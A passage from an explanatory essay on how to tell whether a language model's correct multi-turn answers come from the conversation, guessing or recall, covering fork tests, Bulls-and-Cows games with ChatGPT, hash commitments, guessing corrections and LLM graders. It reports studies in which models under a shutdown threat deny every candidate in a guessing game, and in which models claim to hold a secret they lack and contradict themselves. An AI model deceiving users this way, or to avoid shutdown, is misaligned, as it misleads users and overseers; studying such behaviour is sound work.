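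The proof assumes that the agent could have chosen either word. An agent that plays "planet" in every game would meet both definitions without storing anything, because it could arrive at "planet" again at each turn. This is realistic. Baldelli and colleagues asked models to reveal their secrets, and they describe GPT-OSS 120B as the most extreme case among their models because it named "planet" so often.

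#### The fork test

To find out whether an agent has kept its secret, Baldelli and colleagues make several copies of the conversation after four turns. In one copy, they ask the agent to reveal the secret. In each of five others, they ask whether the secret is a particular candidate. One candidate is the revealed secret, and they choose the other four to fit everything the agent has said. The agent passes if it says yes to the revealed secret and no to the other four, provided it hadn't given the secret away earlier.

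They tested four open models, two from the GPT-OSS family and two from Qwen3, with 50 conversations for each combination of model, agent and task. Besides Hangman, they used a simulated patient with a hidden diagnosis. The table gives the lowest and highest pass rates across the models and the versions of each agent.

| Type of agent | Hangman | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Sees only the visible conversation | 2–12% | 2–26% |
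| Also retrieves stored notes on the conversation (four systems) | 0–14% | 0–50% |
| Keeps all its earlier reasoning | 82–98% | 16–82% |
| Has a private memory and decides when to edit it | 6–92% | 10–68% |
| Has a private memory that a fixed step updates every turn | 30–100% | 16–96% |

The retrieval systems did little better than the plain models, because they store what the two sides said, and neither had said the secret. Private memory helped a great deal, but not for every model. Even with the fixed update step, Qwen3 32B passed only 16 to 20% of the diagnosis tests, probably because it tended to name the condition during the conversation, which counts as a failure.

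The results for the first type of agent assume that the system discards reasoning between turns, but newer interfaces often keep it. The third row is more relevant to models that keep their reasoning. When the conversation forks seems to matter little. With GPT-OSS 120B in Hangman, forking after 2, 4, 6 or 8 turns gave pass rates of 8 to 18% for the plain model and 94 to 100% for the one that kept its reasoning.

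#### Passing or failing for another reason

The fork test still relies on outputs, so its results can have more than one explanation. An agent that chooses "planet" anew in every branch would pass. This may partly explain why GPT-OSS 120B with a retrieval system passed up to half of the diagnosis tests, since it also tended to choose one disease, sarcoidosis.

*Language Models Do Not Have Human-Like Working Memory* (Huang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) gives a clearer example. The researchers gave 17 models a conversation in which the assistant had already said that it was thinking of a number from 1 to 10. They had written that line themselves, so there was no number to remember. They then asked "is it 1?" 200 times, each time in a fresh copy of the conversation, and did the same for the other numbers. If a model had a number in mind and answered honestly, the ten rates of "yes" would add up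 to 1. For most models the sum was close to 0, since they nearly always said no. One version of GPT-4o reached 1.085, but this was a coincidence, since its sum was 2.18 when the range was 1 to 3 and 0.08 when it was 1 to 20.

Failures are ambiguous too. In the diagnosis task, GPT-OSS 20B typically denied every candidate, even though no secret was available to it. In *Lying to Win*, Marioriyad, Rohban and colleagues (2026) treat the same pattern as deception. In their version of Twenty Questions, the model must write its chosen object in a labeled field at every turn, so the choice is in the context. None of their three models denied every object under the plain rules. When told they would be shut down if they lost, Qwen-3-235B denied every object in 42% of games and Gemini-2.5-Flash in about 27%, while GPT-4o never did.

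Deception is a more plausible explanation here than in the diagnosis task, because the object was on record and the denials depended on the threat. But a reader who saw only a series of "no" answers couldn't tell which experiment they came from.

### Bulls-and-Cows

The examples so far concern single replies or a single fork. Kocakir and Ugurdag follow the problem through whole games of Bulls-and-Cows, in which a player tries to guess the host's five-digit number. Its digits are all different and the first is not zero, so there are 9 × 9 × 8 × 7 × 6 = 27,216 possible secrets. After each guess, the host gives the number of correct digits in the right place with a plus sign and the number in the wrong place with a minus sign. If the secret is 12345, the guess 12385 scores +4 and 45987 scores −2.

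A computer can list every number that fits all the answers so far. If no number fits, the host has contradicted itself. Kocakir and Ugurdag simulated hosts that have no secret. One ignored the history and gave each guess an answer plausible on its own. It had contradicted itself in 79% of games by turn 5 and in all of them by turn 7. A host that used the history on 95% of its turns still contradicted itself in 12% of games.

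A host without a secret can also avoid contradictions entirely. At each turn it picks a random number from those that still fit, scores the guess against that number and then forgets it. Let *Cₜ* be the set of numbers that fit after turn *t*, and |*Cₜ*| its size. The probability that this host gives a particular answer at turn *t* is |*Cₜ*| / |*Cₜ*₋₁|, the share of the remaining numbers that would produce that answer. Multiplying these fractions over a game of *T* turns cancels everything except the first and last sizes:

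(|*C*₁| / 27,216) × (|*C*₂| / |*C*₁|) × … × (|*C_T*| / |*C_T*₋₁|) = |*C_T*| / 27,216

An honest host that chose its number at random before the game gives the same series of answers with the same probability, because |*C_T*| of the 27,216 possible secrets would produce those answers. The two hosts therefore satisfy the first premise exactly, over a whole conversation and any series of guesses. In the simulations, the player needed 5.92 guesses on average against either host.

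An adversarial host can exploit this freedom by always giving the answer that leaves the most numbers possible. It never contradicts itself, but it raises the average to 8.37 guesses. Over many games the extra length would look suspicious, but a single game of eight guesses doesn't prove that the host is adversarial, since the honest host's longest game in 300 was also eight.

#### Five games with ChatGPT Voice

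On November 26, 2026, Kocakir and Ugurdag played five number-guessing games against ChatGPT's voice mode. At the start of each game, ChatGPT said it had picked a number. A web page then chose each guess at random from the numbers that still fit ChatGPT's earlier answers, read it aloud, and checked the reply. ChatGPT contradicted itself in all five games, first at turns 4, 5, 5, 7 and 6. Until the first contradiction in each game, its answers narrowed down the possibilities about as fast as an honest host's would.

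In the fourth game, the first six answers left only one possible number, 73685. When that number was guessed, ChatGPT answered +2 instead of +5. ChatGPT was asked for its number at the end of each game. In four games it named a number that contradicted at least four of its earlier answers, and in the fifth it said it had forgotten.

The sample is small and comes from one account, on one day, in Turkish. ChatGPT's memory feature was on, and the experimenter typed in the spoken answers, although the transcripts are public. The contradictions show that some answers were wrong, but not why. ChatGPT may have had no number, or it may have had one and scored the guesses badly. The second explanation is less likely given the numbers it named at the end and the fifth game, in which it answered +1 −3 five times in a row.

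### Fixing the number in advance

Since consistent answers can't prove that the host had chosen a number, Kocakir and Ugurdag propose that the host commit to one before the first guess. Their method uses a *hash function*, which turns any text into a short code. The code is easy to compute, but it is practically impossible to recover the text from it or to find a second text with the same code.

1. A server draws the secret number and a long random string called a salt, and stores both where the model can't read them.
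2. It computes the hash of the salt and the number together, and the user receives this code before guessing.
3. A program scores each guess against the stored number, and the model only passes on the result.
4. After the game, the server reveals the number and the salt. The user hashes them again and compares the result with the original code.

Without the salt, the user could cheat by hashing all 27,216 numbers and looking for the match.

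If the codes match, the number existed before the first guess and nobody has replaced it since. The user can then check each answer against that number. The adversarial host would probably fail this test, because it would have to reveal the number whose hash it published at the start, and its answers would probably not fit that number. If the answers leave only one possible number, a number that the host picked at random at the start and never used has a 1 in 27,216 chance of matching it.

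When Baldelli and colleagues confronted Gemini 3 about its missing word, its response included a similar proposal, to print a hash at the start of a new game. That wouldn't have been enough, because a hash can't be turned back into the word. In the next turn, Gemini would have had the hash but not the word, unless some other part of the system had kept it.

A commitment is also less useful when the earlier result is public. In the workshop conversation, the 1,140 has been in the transcript since turn 2, so it clearly came before the 95, but the model may not have used it. In Bulls-and-Cows, a long series of answers that fits the committed number is good evidence that the model used that number, because nothing else in the game would produce those answers. The 95 is weaker evidence that the model used the 1,140, because the model could also have calculated 95 from the user's own figures.

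### Would enough varied questions settle it?

Testing a model on hundreds of varied workshop questions rules out many unsound methods, but it can miss one that rarely fails. Varied questions expose a model that always says 95, whether from a guess or from a textbook it remembers, and one that subtracts the days. More generally, a method that fails on a share ε of cases answers *m* randomly chosen questions correctly with probability (1 − ε)^*m*. If it fails half the time, it will almost certainly get at least one of ten questions wrong. If it fails in 1% of cases, it has a 37% chance of passing 100 questions and a 5% chance of passing 300.

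Rare failures are therefore hard to find from a model's answers alone. Srivastava (2026) proves in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* that the possible error of a test that relies on those answers can't fall below a certain level if the number of questions times the share of failing cases stays small. Choosing each question based on earlier replies doesn't remove this limit. The problem is worst when users ask about situations the testers hardly sampled.

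Even in principle, a finite list of answers also cannot establish which rule produced them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) describes Saul Kripke's example of someone who has never added numbers larger than 57. A skeptic suggests that by "plus" this person has always meant "quus", an operation that agrees with addition for smaller numbers and otherwise gives 5. All the person's past sums fit both rules, and some rule of this kind would fit any finite list of sums. Kripke rightly calls the suggestion "absolutely wild" for a person, but a milder version is quite plausible for a language model, which could add numbers of the sizes common in its training text correctly but make mistakes on larger ones.

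Further questions could expose any such rule if they reach the cases where it fails, but they can't expose a method that is right every time. The model that takes off the 5% twice and shrinks the boxes to match would answer any number of workshop questions correctly, and so would the model that recomputes everything from the daily output. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) similarly concludes that a finite set of behavioral tests for whether a model is aligned with human intentions leaves several explanations possible, and that data from inside the model could reduce their number.

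Which of these methods the model uses matters when an earlier turn contains a mistake, such as 1,104 in place of 1,140, because dividing carries the mistake forward and recomputing avoids it. The two methods give the same answer in every conversation without errors, so we can't predict from a perfect score on such conversations what the model will do with an error.

Varied questions also test new replies rather than the original one. A high score makes it unlikely that the model guessed in the original conversation, but it doesn't show whether the 95 came from the 1,140 or the 240.

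## Estimating the share of guessing and prior knowledge

We may not be able to tell whether one particular answer was a guess, but we can estimate how many of a model's correct answers are. Suppose a model uses a sound method with probability *s* and guesses the rest of the time. The sound method always succeeds, and a guess succeeds with probability *g*. The share of correct answers that are guesses is then

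P(guess | correct) = (1 − *s*)*g* / (*s* + (1 − *s*)*g*)

Suppose the question about boxes has four options, so a blind guess is right with probability *g* = 0.25, and the model solves it by the sound method with probability *s* = 0.6. Out of 100 such questions, the model gets 60 right by the sound method and 10 of the other 40 right by guessing. Guesses make up 10 of the 70 correct answers, or 14%. If the model has to produce the number itself and a guess is right only once in 100 tries, the share falls below 1%.

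| | *g* = 0.01 | *g* = 0.25 | *g* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *s* = 0.9 | 0.1% | 3% | 5% |
| *s* = 0.6 | 0.7% | 14% | 25% |
| *s* = 0.2 | 4% | 50% | 67% |

Dividing 1,140 by 12 and starting again from 240 parts a day both count as sound methods here, so the formula estimates luck but can't show whether the model used turn 2.

### The correction for guessing

Usually we know only the model's accuracy, *p* = *s* + (1 − *s*)*g*. Examiners have the same problem with multiple-choice tests, and the classical correction for guessing solves this equation for *s*:

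*s* = (*p* − *g*) / (1 − *g*)

With *k* options and blind guessing, this amounts to subtracting the number of wrong answers divided by *k* − 1 from the number of right answers. For example, a model might get 70 right and 30 wrong on four-option questions. Blind guesses on these questions are wrong three times as often as they are right, so the 30 wrong answers suggest 10 lucky ones, and the corrected score is 70 − 30/3 = 60.

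The correction counts every wrong answer as a failed guess, although a model can also use the right method and make a mistake. It also assumes that the model guesses at random among all four options. If the model can rule out two of them, half its guesses succeed, it gets 80 questions right, and the correction gives 73 instead of 60. The correction can also give too low a number, because a tempting wrong option can make guesses succeed less often than chance. For example, a test writer would probably include 100 boxes among the options to catch anyone who forgets the defective parts.

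The formula also treats each answer separately, but the turns of a conversation affect one another. Suppose a model uses a sound method throughout 60% of conversations and guesses at every turn in the other 40%, with four options each time. After one correct answer, the chance that it is guessing is 14%, and after three in a row the chance falls to 1%. If the model instead chose between the method and a guess separately at each turn, the third correct answer would still have a 14% chance of being a guess.

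In *Modeling and Predicting Multi-Turn Answer Instability in Large Language Models*, He, Ramachandran and colleagues (2025) asked two older models multiple-choice questions and then sent "Think again", "Are you sure?" or "You are wrong" nine times in a row. Two probabilities described the results fairly well: *p*_TF, that a correct answer is followed by a wrong one, and *p*_FT, that a wrong answer is followed by a correct one. If these stay constant, accuracy approaches *p*_FT / (*p*_TF + *p*_FT). When they told GPT-4.1-nano "You are wrong" on math word problems, this long-run accuracy was 21.8%, down from 31.5% at the first turn.

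Accuracy can also rise by chance. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, GPT-4.1-nano started at about 10% and gained roughly 2 points over the following turns. He, Ramachandran and colleagues suggest that the model may have been switching answers at random. A model that picks at random from *k* options at every turn will average 1/*k*, even if its first answers were less accurate than that.

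### Asking the question without the conversation

The simplest control is to ask the last question on its own. Without turns 1 and 2, the question about boxes contains no production figures, so a model that still answers 95 must have recalled or guessed the number. The accuracy without the conversation, *p*₀, measures how often recall and informed guesses succeed, and can replace *g* in the correction.

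Suppose a model gets 90% of questions right with the conversation and 40% without it. The corrected estimate of how often it used the conversation successfully is (0.9 − 0.4) / (1 − 0.4), or 83% of the questions. About 7% of its correct answers would then come from recall or guessing. But this assumes that the model falls back on recall only when it fails to use the conversation. If it recalls the answer whenever it can, the share could be as high as 40/90, or 44%, with the same two accuracies.

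Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026) ran this comparison in *Recalling Too Well*, using short artificial conversations in which a user expresses a misconception related to the question that follows. On 398 science and medical questions, GPT-5.2 scored 87.9% both with and without the conversation. On 200 moral dilemmas, it scored 94.8% without the conversation and 89.7% with it. A correct answer to one of these questions is therefore very weak evidence that the model used the conversation.

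A conversation can change individual answers without changing overall accuracy, because gains and losses can cancel out. Bensal and colleagues therefore also compared the answers question by question. With the conversation, GPT-5.2 got 2.9% of the science questions wrong that it had answered correctly without it. But it also got 2.2% wrong when they asked again without any conversation, so most of this could be random variation. On the moral dilemmas the figures were 6.1% and 1.3%, which is a clearer sign of influence. In another version, the user's view was correct and the assistant agreed. About 40% of the science answers that had been wrong without the conversation were now right, as were 72% of the moral ones, although some would probably have changed on a second attempt anyway.

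Similar tests withhold documents to show how much models can answer from training. *LastingBench* (2025) reports that leading models of the time reached scores of 0.35 on 2WikiMQA and 0.41 on HotpotQA without seeing the documents the questions were about. Four Qwen models scored 0.24 to 0.28 on these two question sets, but only 0.07 to 0.12 on a third, MuSiQue. *LastingBench* attributes the high scores to memorization, but some of these questions have only two plausible answers, so guessing probably contributed.

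One way to use such a baseline is to keep only the questions a model gets wrong without the context. *HumanVQA* (2026) did this for 960 questions about images, after finding that models got 49 to 60% right with the image withheld. For conversations, it would be better to ask each question several times without the history. A model guessing among four options will get three quarters of the questions wrong on a single attempt, so those questions will be kept, but it will get a quarter of them right on its next guess.

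#### Benchmarks for conversational memory

LoCoMo and LongMemEval are two widely used tests of whether a system can answer questions about long past conversations. A model without the history could still score above zero on them, because some of their questions don't depend on a stated fact. *ContextFact* (2026) counts 96 questions among 1,540 from LoCoMo that combine the conversation with background knowledge. *From Unstructured Recall to Schema-Grounded Memory* (2026) objects that some questions have no factual answer in the conversation, such as "What might John's financial status be?", which a model could answer with a reasonable guess.

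LongMemEval also rewards models for declining to answer when the history doesn't contain the information. Declining is the correct response to 30 of its 500 questions (Chanhnourack, 2026, *Auditing Long-Term Memory Evaluation*). A model that had no history and always said it didn't know would therefore score 6%.

*Can LLMs Reason Over Long Horizons?* (2026) comes close to a no-history test by giving four models only the recent part of each LongMemEval history. Three scored 7.6%, 9.0% and 16.0%, not far above that 6%. The fourth, a Mistral model, scored 66.4%, but only 19.2% with the full history. A long history can evidently make a model worse at questions it could otherwise answer. The correction then gives a negative number, which isn't a valid share.

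Other results suggest that correct answers are common even without the relevant evidence. *BioMem* (2026) tested memory systems, which look up stored pieces of earlier conversations, on 325 medical questions. Two of the systems correctly answered 33% and 27% of the questions for which they retrieved none of the memories marked as necessary. Those questions may have been easier, or other retrieved text may have contained the answer. *BioMem* warns against a causal reading.

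Withholding the conversation is a valid control only if no other part of the system has stored it. In one condition of *Locas* (2026), the model receives LoCoMo questions without the dialogue. But it has already processed the dialogue and stored information from it in additional parameters, so a correct answer may still come from the conversation.

Small differences between the two conditions are also hard to interpret. Chanhnourack ran the same system twice on LongMemEval and got 479 and 475 correct answers, with eight questions changing between right and wrong. Regrading the first set of answers with the same automatic judge changed three verdicts.

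### Replacing real facts with invented ones

A tester can fill the conversation with facts that the model can't have learned in training, rather than remove it. *SynthWorlds* (Gu, Bhat and colleagues, 2025) provides two collections of more than 6,000 documents, with facts that connect in the same way in both. One uses real names and the other invented ones, so Geoffrey Hinton becomes Caleb Ardent and the University of Toronto becomes the University of Metrovale. The paper also provides 1,200 pairs of questions. Answering them requires combining several facts, for example to work out who gave their name to the city where a certain actor was born.

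The researchers tested six models and scored each answer from 0 to 100 by how many words it shared with the correct one. Without documents, the models scored about 20 with real names and almost 0 with invented ones. Given ten documents that included all the necessary ones, they did at least as well with invented names as with real ones. This is good evidence that the models can answer from the text alone, but they could still have recalled some of the answers when the names were real.

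In a second task, the models had to get from one page to another by following links, and Gu and colleagues found outside knowledge in the written reasoning. When the names were real and GPT-5-mini saw only the links, it mentioned something that had not appeared on any page so far in 48% of its steps. Adding the text of the pages reduced this to 35%, so the model still drew on its training when it had more to read. With invented names, such mentions never occurred.

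Invented names prevent a model from recalling particular facts, but it can still use general knowledge, such as the fact that hospitals have doctors. Gu and colleagues deliberately kept such knowledge useful. Changing names also doesn't remove arithmetic skills the model has already learned, such as division.

*Structural Chain-of-Thought* (2026) goes further by changing what the arithmetic symbols mean in GSM8K, a set of school math problems, while keeping the stories. For instance, it may define *a* + *b* as the usual sum minus 2. Each problem comes with its own definitions, so a remembered solution will usually be wrong. But a model may also fail because the rules are unfamiliar, even if it could have solved the ordinary problem without remembering the solution.

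### Changing the names and numbers

A less drastic control is to keep the problem and change its details. Moving the workshop problem to a bakery tests whether the model relies on the familiar wording, but the answer is still 95, so a model that remembers the answer will pass. Changing the defect rate to 10% makes the remembered answer wrong. It also matters which number is changed, because the method that subtracts the working days from the boxes gives the correct answer for any number of days.

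GSM-Symbolic, published by Mirzadeh and colleagues in 2025, applied this idea to 100 problems from GSM8K. They turned each problem into a template and generated 50 versions with new names and numbers. The 25 models they tested tended to do worse on the new versions, which the researchers took as a sign that the models lacked genuine reasoning ability.

Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, repeated the test on 20 of the models and came to a more cautious conclusion. There were only 100 original problems, so each counted for one percentage point of accuracy, and the 50 versions of each problem are not independent evidence. After accounting for this, they found a statistically significant change in accuracy for only 8 models.

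The new versions also tended to contain larger numbers, which make the arithmetic harder. After allowing for this, the difference between versions was no longer significant for four of the eight models. When the models wrote a short program and a computer did the arithmetic, the size of the numbers no longer had a significant effect. For two models, Długosz and colleagues found no explanation other than patterns learned in training. All the models had fewer than 30 billion parameters and none were recent, so these results are weak evidence about today's best models.

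*LPDS* (2026) adds more names and objects to the templates but keeps their number ranges, so anyone comparing its problems with the GSM8K originals would still need to account for the size of the numbers.

### Repeated sampling and the B-score

We can also run the same conversation many times. If a model is guessing the number of boxes, it may answer 95 in one run and 92 or 96 in others. If it answers 95 in all 30 runs, random guessing is unlikely. But a repeated answer can still be a guess, because models produce some guesses much more often than others. Vo, Taesiri and colleagues (2025) found in *B-score* that GPT-4o chose 7 about 70% of the time when they asked it for a random digit.

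To detect such preferences, they compared two ways of asking a question 30 times. In the first, each question starts a new conversation. In the second, all 30 are in the same conversation, so the model can see its previous answers. The *B-score* of an answer *a* is the difference between its frequencies:

B(*a*) = P_single(*a*) − P_multi(*a*)

Within a single conversation, GPT-4o chose 7 only about 10% of the time, so the B-score of 7 was about 0.6. A high score means that the model often gives an answer, but does so much less once its earlier answers are in the context. It is also evidence that the later answers depended on earlier turns, because the question stayed the same and only the conversation before it differed. With 30 samples, though, chance can easily shift a frequency by 10 percentage points, so a small difference on any one question is weak evidence.

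Vo and colleagues tested eight models on 36 questions, including requests for opinions, random choices and facts. On hard factual questions, GPT-4o gave its most frequent answer in 68% of separate conversations, but in 39% of turns when the question was repeated within one conversation. Seeing its earlier answers therefore often led it to try others.

Some wrong answers are more stable. On the hard questions where a model's most frequent answer was wrong, that answer's average B-score was 0.03 for Gemini 1.5 Flash and −0.06 for Gemini 1.5 Pro. On average, these models gave that answer about as often when they could see their earlier replies as when they could not, although the difference may have been larger on individual questions, in either direction. A model that always subtracts the working days from the boxes would repeat its mistakes just as consistently.

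A stable correct answer can come from memory. One of the hard questions asks for the 50th decimal digit of pi, which is 0. A model that has memorized the digits and one that calculates them correctly will both give this answer in every run, with or without their earlier replies, so both have a B-score of zero.

The B-score also adds little to simple repetition for spotting wrong answers. On three standard benchmarks, Vo and colleagues accepted or rejected answers according to how often they appeared in separate conversations. Adding the B-score improved these decisions by only 0.2 to 0.8 percentage points for the four models.

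### Applying a rate to one answer

To apply these estimates to one answer, we have to decide which other questions to compare it with. Suppose someone asks the question about boxes 30 times without the conversation and never gets 95. The chance of a correct guess is then probably below 10%, since at 10% there would be only a 4% chance of 30 misses in a row. With *s* = 0.6, the chance that the original 95 was a guess is at most about 6%.

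But the 0.6 comes from other questions, so the estimate depends on which ones are used. If the model uses a sound method in 95% of short conversations and 20% of long ones, the same calculation gives a 0.5% chance that a correct answer was a guess in a short conversation and a 29% chance in a long one. Rerunning the original conversation avoids having to choose other questions, but a model that usually calculates the answer may still have guessed the first time.

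The test without the conversation cannot show whether the model needed the 1,140, because it removes both that number and the user's own figures.

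## Grading the written steps and citations

If the model writes out its calculation in turn 3, a grader can check the steps as well as the answer, 95. The line "1,140 / 12 = 95" suggests that the model built on turn 2, while "100 boxes − 5 = 95" reveals a mistake that the grader could not detect from the answer alone. The grader can be a person, a program or another language model.

### Checking a derivation

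A grader first splits the text into steps, often one per sentence or line. Lee and Hockenmaier point out that models format their reasoning differently, so the same rule can produce steps of very different sizes.

The grader then links each step to the statements it relies on. *When the Chain Breaks* (2026) automates this by showing a language model all the reasoning before a step and asking which parts are its premises. In the workshop conversation, the links look like this:

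| Turn | Step | Relies on |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 240 × 0.95 = 228 | The user's daily output and defect rate |
| 2 | 228 × 5 = 1,140 | The result of turn 1 and the user's 5 days |
| 3 | 1,140 / 12 = 95 | The result of turn 2 and the user's box size |

*Diagnostic Analysis for Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) represents such links as a graph, with an arrow from each step to every step that uses its result. If the 228 is wrong, the arrows show that the 1,140 and the 95 are affected too.

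Finally, the grader tests each step. *Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains Improve Error Identification in Math reasoning with LLMs* (2025) uses three checks. First, a language model checks the mathematics within the step. Second, it checks whether the step follows from its premises, without seeing the rest of the reasoning. Third, the grader follows the links to see whether a step that passes both checks relies on an earlier mistake. The table applies these checks to five ways of reaching 95.

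| Written in turn 3 | Arithmetic correct | Follows from its premises | Premises correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,140 / 12 = 95 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 240 × 5 / 12 = 100, less 5% = 95 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 240 × 5 / 12 = 100, 100 − 5 days = 95 | Yes | No | Yes |
| 1,140 / 10 = 114, 114 × 5/6 = 95 | Yes | No | Yes |
| 1,150 / 12 = 95.8, so 95 full boxes | Yes | Yes | No |

The first two rows pass every check and differ only in their links. One link leads to turn 2 and the other to the user's own figures. The last row passes if the grader sees only turn 3, because the mistake is in turn 2.

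The second check hides most of the conversation from the grader because 95 follows from the user's figures. A grader who sees everything and asks only whether 95 is right could approve a step that subtracts days from boxes. A search for contradictions can miss this mistake for the same reason. *When the Chain Breaks* translates steps into formulas for Z3, a program that determines whether a set of formulas can all be true together. "There are 95 boxes" doesn't contradict anything in the conversation, so Z3 could reveal the mistake only if the translation also included the rule the model had used.

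*Beyond the Final Answer* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar method to agents that use software tools. An "evidence bank" records each tool call, its input and its result, and a language model judges whether the agent's next thought can be derived from the bank. A thought that relies on the agent's own knowledge fails even if it is true, which makes the method useful for spotting recall. With the bank, Claude Sonnet 4 correctly judged 95.2% of the thoughts in a test set, up from 89.7% without it, but o3-mini stayed at 94.7%. Kim and colleagues created the test set's errors by inserting them into correct solutions, and such errors may be easier to notice than errors that agents make on their own.

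### Correct answers with faulty steps

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *TurnBench-MS*, checked models' reasoning over several rounds of a code-breaking game. The model has to find the one three-digit code, using digits from 1 to 5, that passes all the verifiers. Each of the four to six verifiers tests one property of the code, such as whether the second digit equals the third. The model is told which properties a verifier might be testing, but not which one it is. In each round it proposes a code, tests it against up to three verifiers, and then either submits a final answer or goes on to another round.

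The researchers know each verifier's rule, so they can check whether the model's written conclusions are true. They used Gemini 2.5 Flash to extract the conclusions and compare them with the truth. In 120 outputs checked by hand, Gemini missed 13.7% of the conclusions, but 99.4% of its comparisons were correct.

The best model, o4-mini, won 81.5% of 270 standard games. It still won 32% of the games in which it drew a wrong conclusion about a verifier and never corrected it. Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-R1 won between 8 and 13% of such games.

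We can combine these rates with the overall results to work out how many of the wins involved a faulty conclusion. If all the rates cover the same 270 games, o4-mini's numbers are consistent with 28 games that had an uncorrected mistake, of which it won 9. It won 220 games overall, so about 4% of its wins included such a mistake. For the other three models, the share is 3 to 6%.

Some of these wins involved more than luck. A random code has a 1 in 125 chance of being right, and a model that misunderstands one verifier can still find the right code using the others. Some mistakes also count as uncorrected only because the model never wrote about the misunderstood verifier again.

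Five people who had never played the game won 96% of their standard games on average. They won 94% in a harder version, where each response secretly came from a different verifier than the one the player had asked. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, won 18% of games in that version. All the models tested date from 2025 or earlier, so the gap is weak evidence about today's models.

#### Small models

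*When Small Models Are Right for Wrong Reasons* (Advani, 2026) reports a much higher rate of faulty reasoning. It covers 10,734 written solutions by three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, on school math, science questions and questions that require combining facts from several documents. The reasoning was flawed in 50% of Mistral-7B's correct answers, 55% of Llama-3-8B's and 69% of Qwen-2.5-7B's.

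For example, a model might compute 15% of 80 as "80 × 0.2 = 12". The answer is right, but the written steps contain two mistakes that cancel, as in several of the workshop routes. The factor should be 0.15, and 80 × 0.2 is 16.

Three language models scored each step 1 if it was correct, 0.5 if it was partly flawed and 0 if it was wrong. Advani counted a solution as flawed if its average was below 0.8, so the result depends on the number of steps. Suppose the workshop model writes 240 × 5 = 1,200, 1,200 / 12 = 100 and 100 − 5 = 95. If one of these three steps is wrong, the solution scores 0.67 and counts as flawed. If the model first restates the daily output and the box size as two separate, correct steps, the score rises to 0.8 and the same reasoning passes. A two-step solution with one partly flawed step scores 0.75 and fails. Advani acknowledges that an average can miss problems with a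 solution as a whole.

The judges' agreement on 500 steps was 0.657, measured by Fleiss' kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

The judges therefore achieved about two thirds of the agreement that was possible beyond chance. They could still have agreed on wrong grades, because language models can make the same mistakes.

The exact grading method is also unclear. The paper's appendix names different judge models, which answer yes or no to whether a supplied text fully supports the step. If the judges were asked that question, they may have marked correct steps as flawed because the text didn't mention them. I would therefore treat the 50 to 69% as a rough indication that flawed reasoning is common in small models, not as a measured rate of lucky answers.

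#### Larger models

Advani's figures don't show how often larger models reason badly, and other studies have found opposite trends. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) describes earlier work in which answers were correct about 16 percentage points more often than the reasoning behind them. A study from 2024 found that this gap grew with model size, perhaps because larger models could more often recall the answer without reasoning. But *Stress-Testing* found the smallest gaps in the best and largest models.

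The rate of invalid reasoning behind correct answers also depends on how difficult the problems are. Lee and Hockenmaier cite results from ProcessBench, a collection of graded solutions, in which this rate reached 51.8% on olympiad-level problems.

Several studies have had experts grade proofs written by stronger models. On the research-level questions of *IMProofBench* (2025), since updated with newer models, GPT-5.4 gave a complete solution in an estimated 49% of cases. It scored 75% on the 40 questions that also ask for a final answer that a program can check. Because the two percentages cover different sets of questions, the gap between them doesn't measure how often a correct answer came with a failed proof. The correlation between final-answer scores and the experts' grades was only 0.51, so a correct answer did not reliably come with a good proof.

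In *QEDBENCH* (2026), experts graded university-level proofs by five models, including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3.0 Pro. In analysis, the branch of mathematics that includes calculus, models often averaged about 0.88 out of 1, but fewer of their proofs reached the 0.9 needed to pass. Many proofs were nearly right but lacked a precise logical step.

Such gaps can be hard to notice. *Failure Modes of Large Language Models on Research-Level Mathematics* (2026) examines eight failed proofs and finds that each relied on a claim it didn't justify. Models also rarely warned the reader in *The Open Proof Corpus* (2025), where only 114 of more than 1,700 incorrect solutions stated that the model couldn't solve the problem. OpenAI's o3 wrote 109 of those 114.

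GPT-5.4 and GPT-5 Pro are older than the GPT-6 models, which probably make fewer such mistakes. These studies still show that a model can find the answers to very hard problems and yet fail to justify them.

### How reliable the graders are

Language models do much of this grading, so their own mistakes affect the results. In *C²-Faith*, Mittal and Arike (2026) tested three models as judges on 450 math solutions in which human annotators had approved every step. Mittal and Arike replaced one step near the middle of each solution with a plausible but illogical version. The judges saw either that step with the steps before it, or the whole solution. They also saw the original solutions, so that false alarms could be measured.

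| Judge | Single step: errors caught | Single step: false alarms | Whole solution: flagged with an error | Whole solution: false alarms | Whole solution: right step named |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 83% | 11% | 89% | 55% | 58% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 95% | 30% | 88% | 49% | 56% |
| o4-mini | 92% | 10% | 94% | 40% | 68% |

False alarms on whole solutions can greatly inflate estimates of how common faulty reasoning is. Suppose o4-mini grades 100 solutions, 10 of which are flawed. It would flag about 9 of the flawed solutions and 36 of the 90 correct ones, giving an estimated rate of about 45% instead of 10%. Only about one in five of the flagged solutions would be flawed.

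If we know a judge's detection rate *d* and false alarm rate *f*, we can correct the share *m* that it flags, much as examiners correct for guessing:

true share = (*m* − *f*) / (*d* − *f*)

For o4-mini, (0.458 − 0.404) / (0.942 − 0.404) recovers the 10%. But these rates come from competition-style mathematics with artificial errors, and may be quite different for a conversation about a workshop. We can't apply this correction to the 50 to 69% because Advani's judges were different models and scored individual steps.

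Judges also tend to overlook missing steps. Mittal and Arike deleted 70% of the steps from the middle of the solutions and asked judges to rate the completeness of the reasoning from 0 to 4. The judges gave average scores of 2.9 to 3.3. GPT-4.1 gave 2.2 when it could see which steps were missing, although this reference score also comes from a language model.

Somewhat newer models aren't clearly better at finding the faulty step. In *Correct Prediction, Wrong Steps?*, Ling, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested o4-mini and three newer small models, including GPT-5.4-nano and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The models identified the first error in 58 to 66% of cases. Telling them the correct answer to the problem barely helped, changing the range to 59 to 67%.

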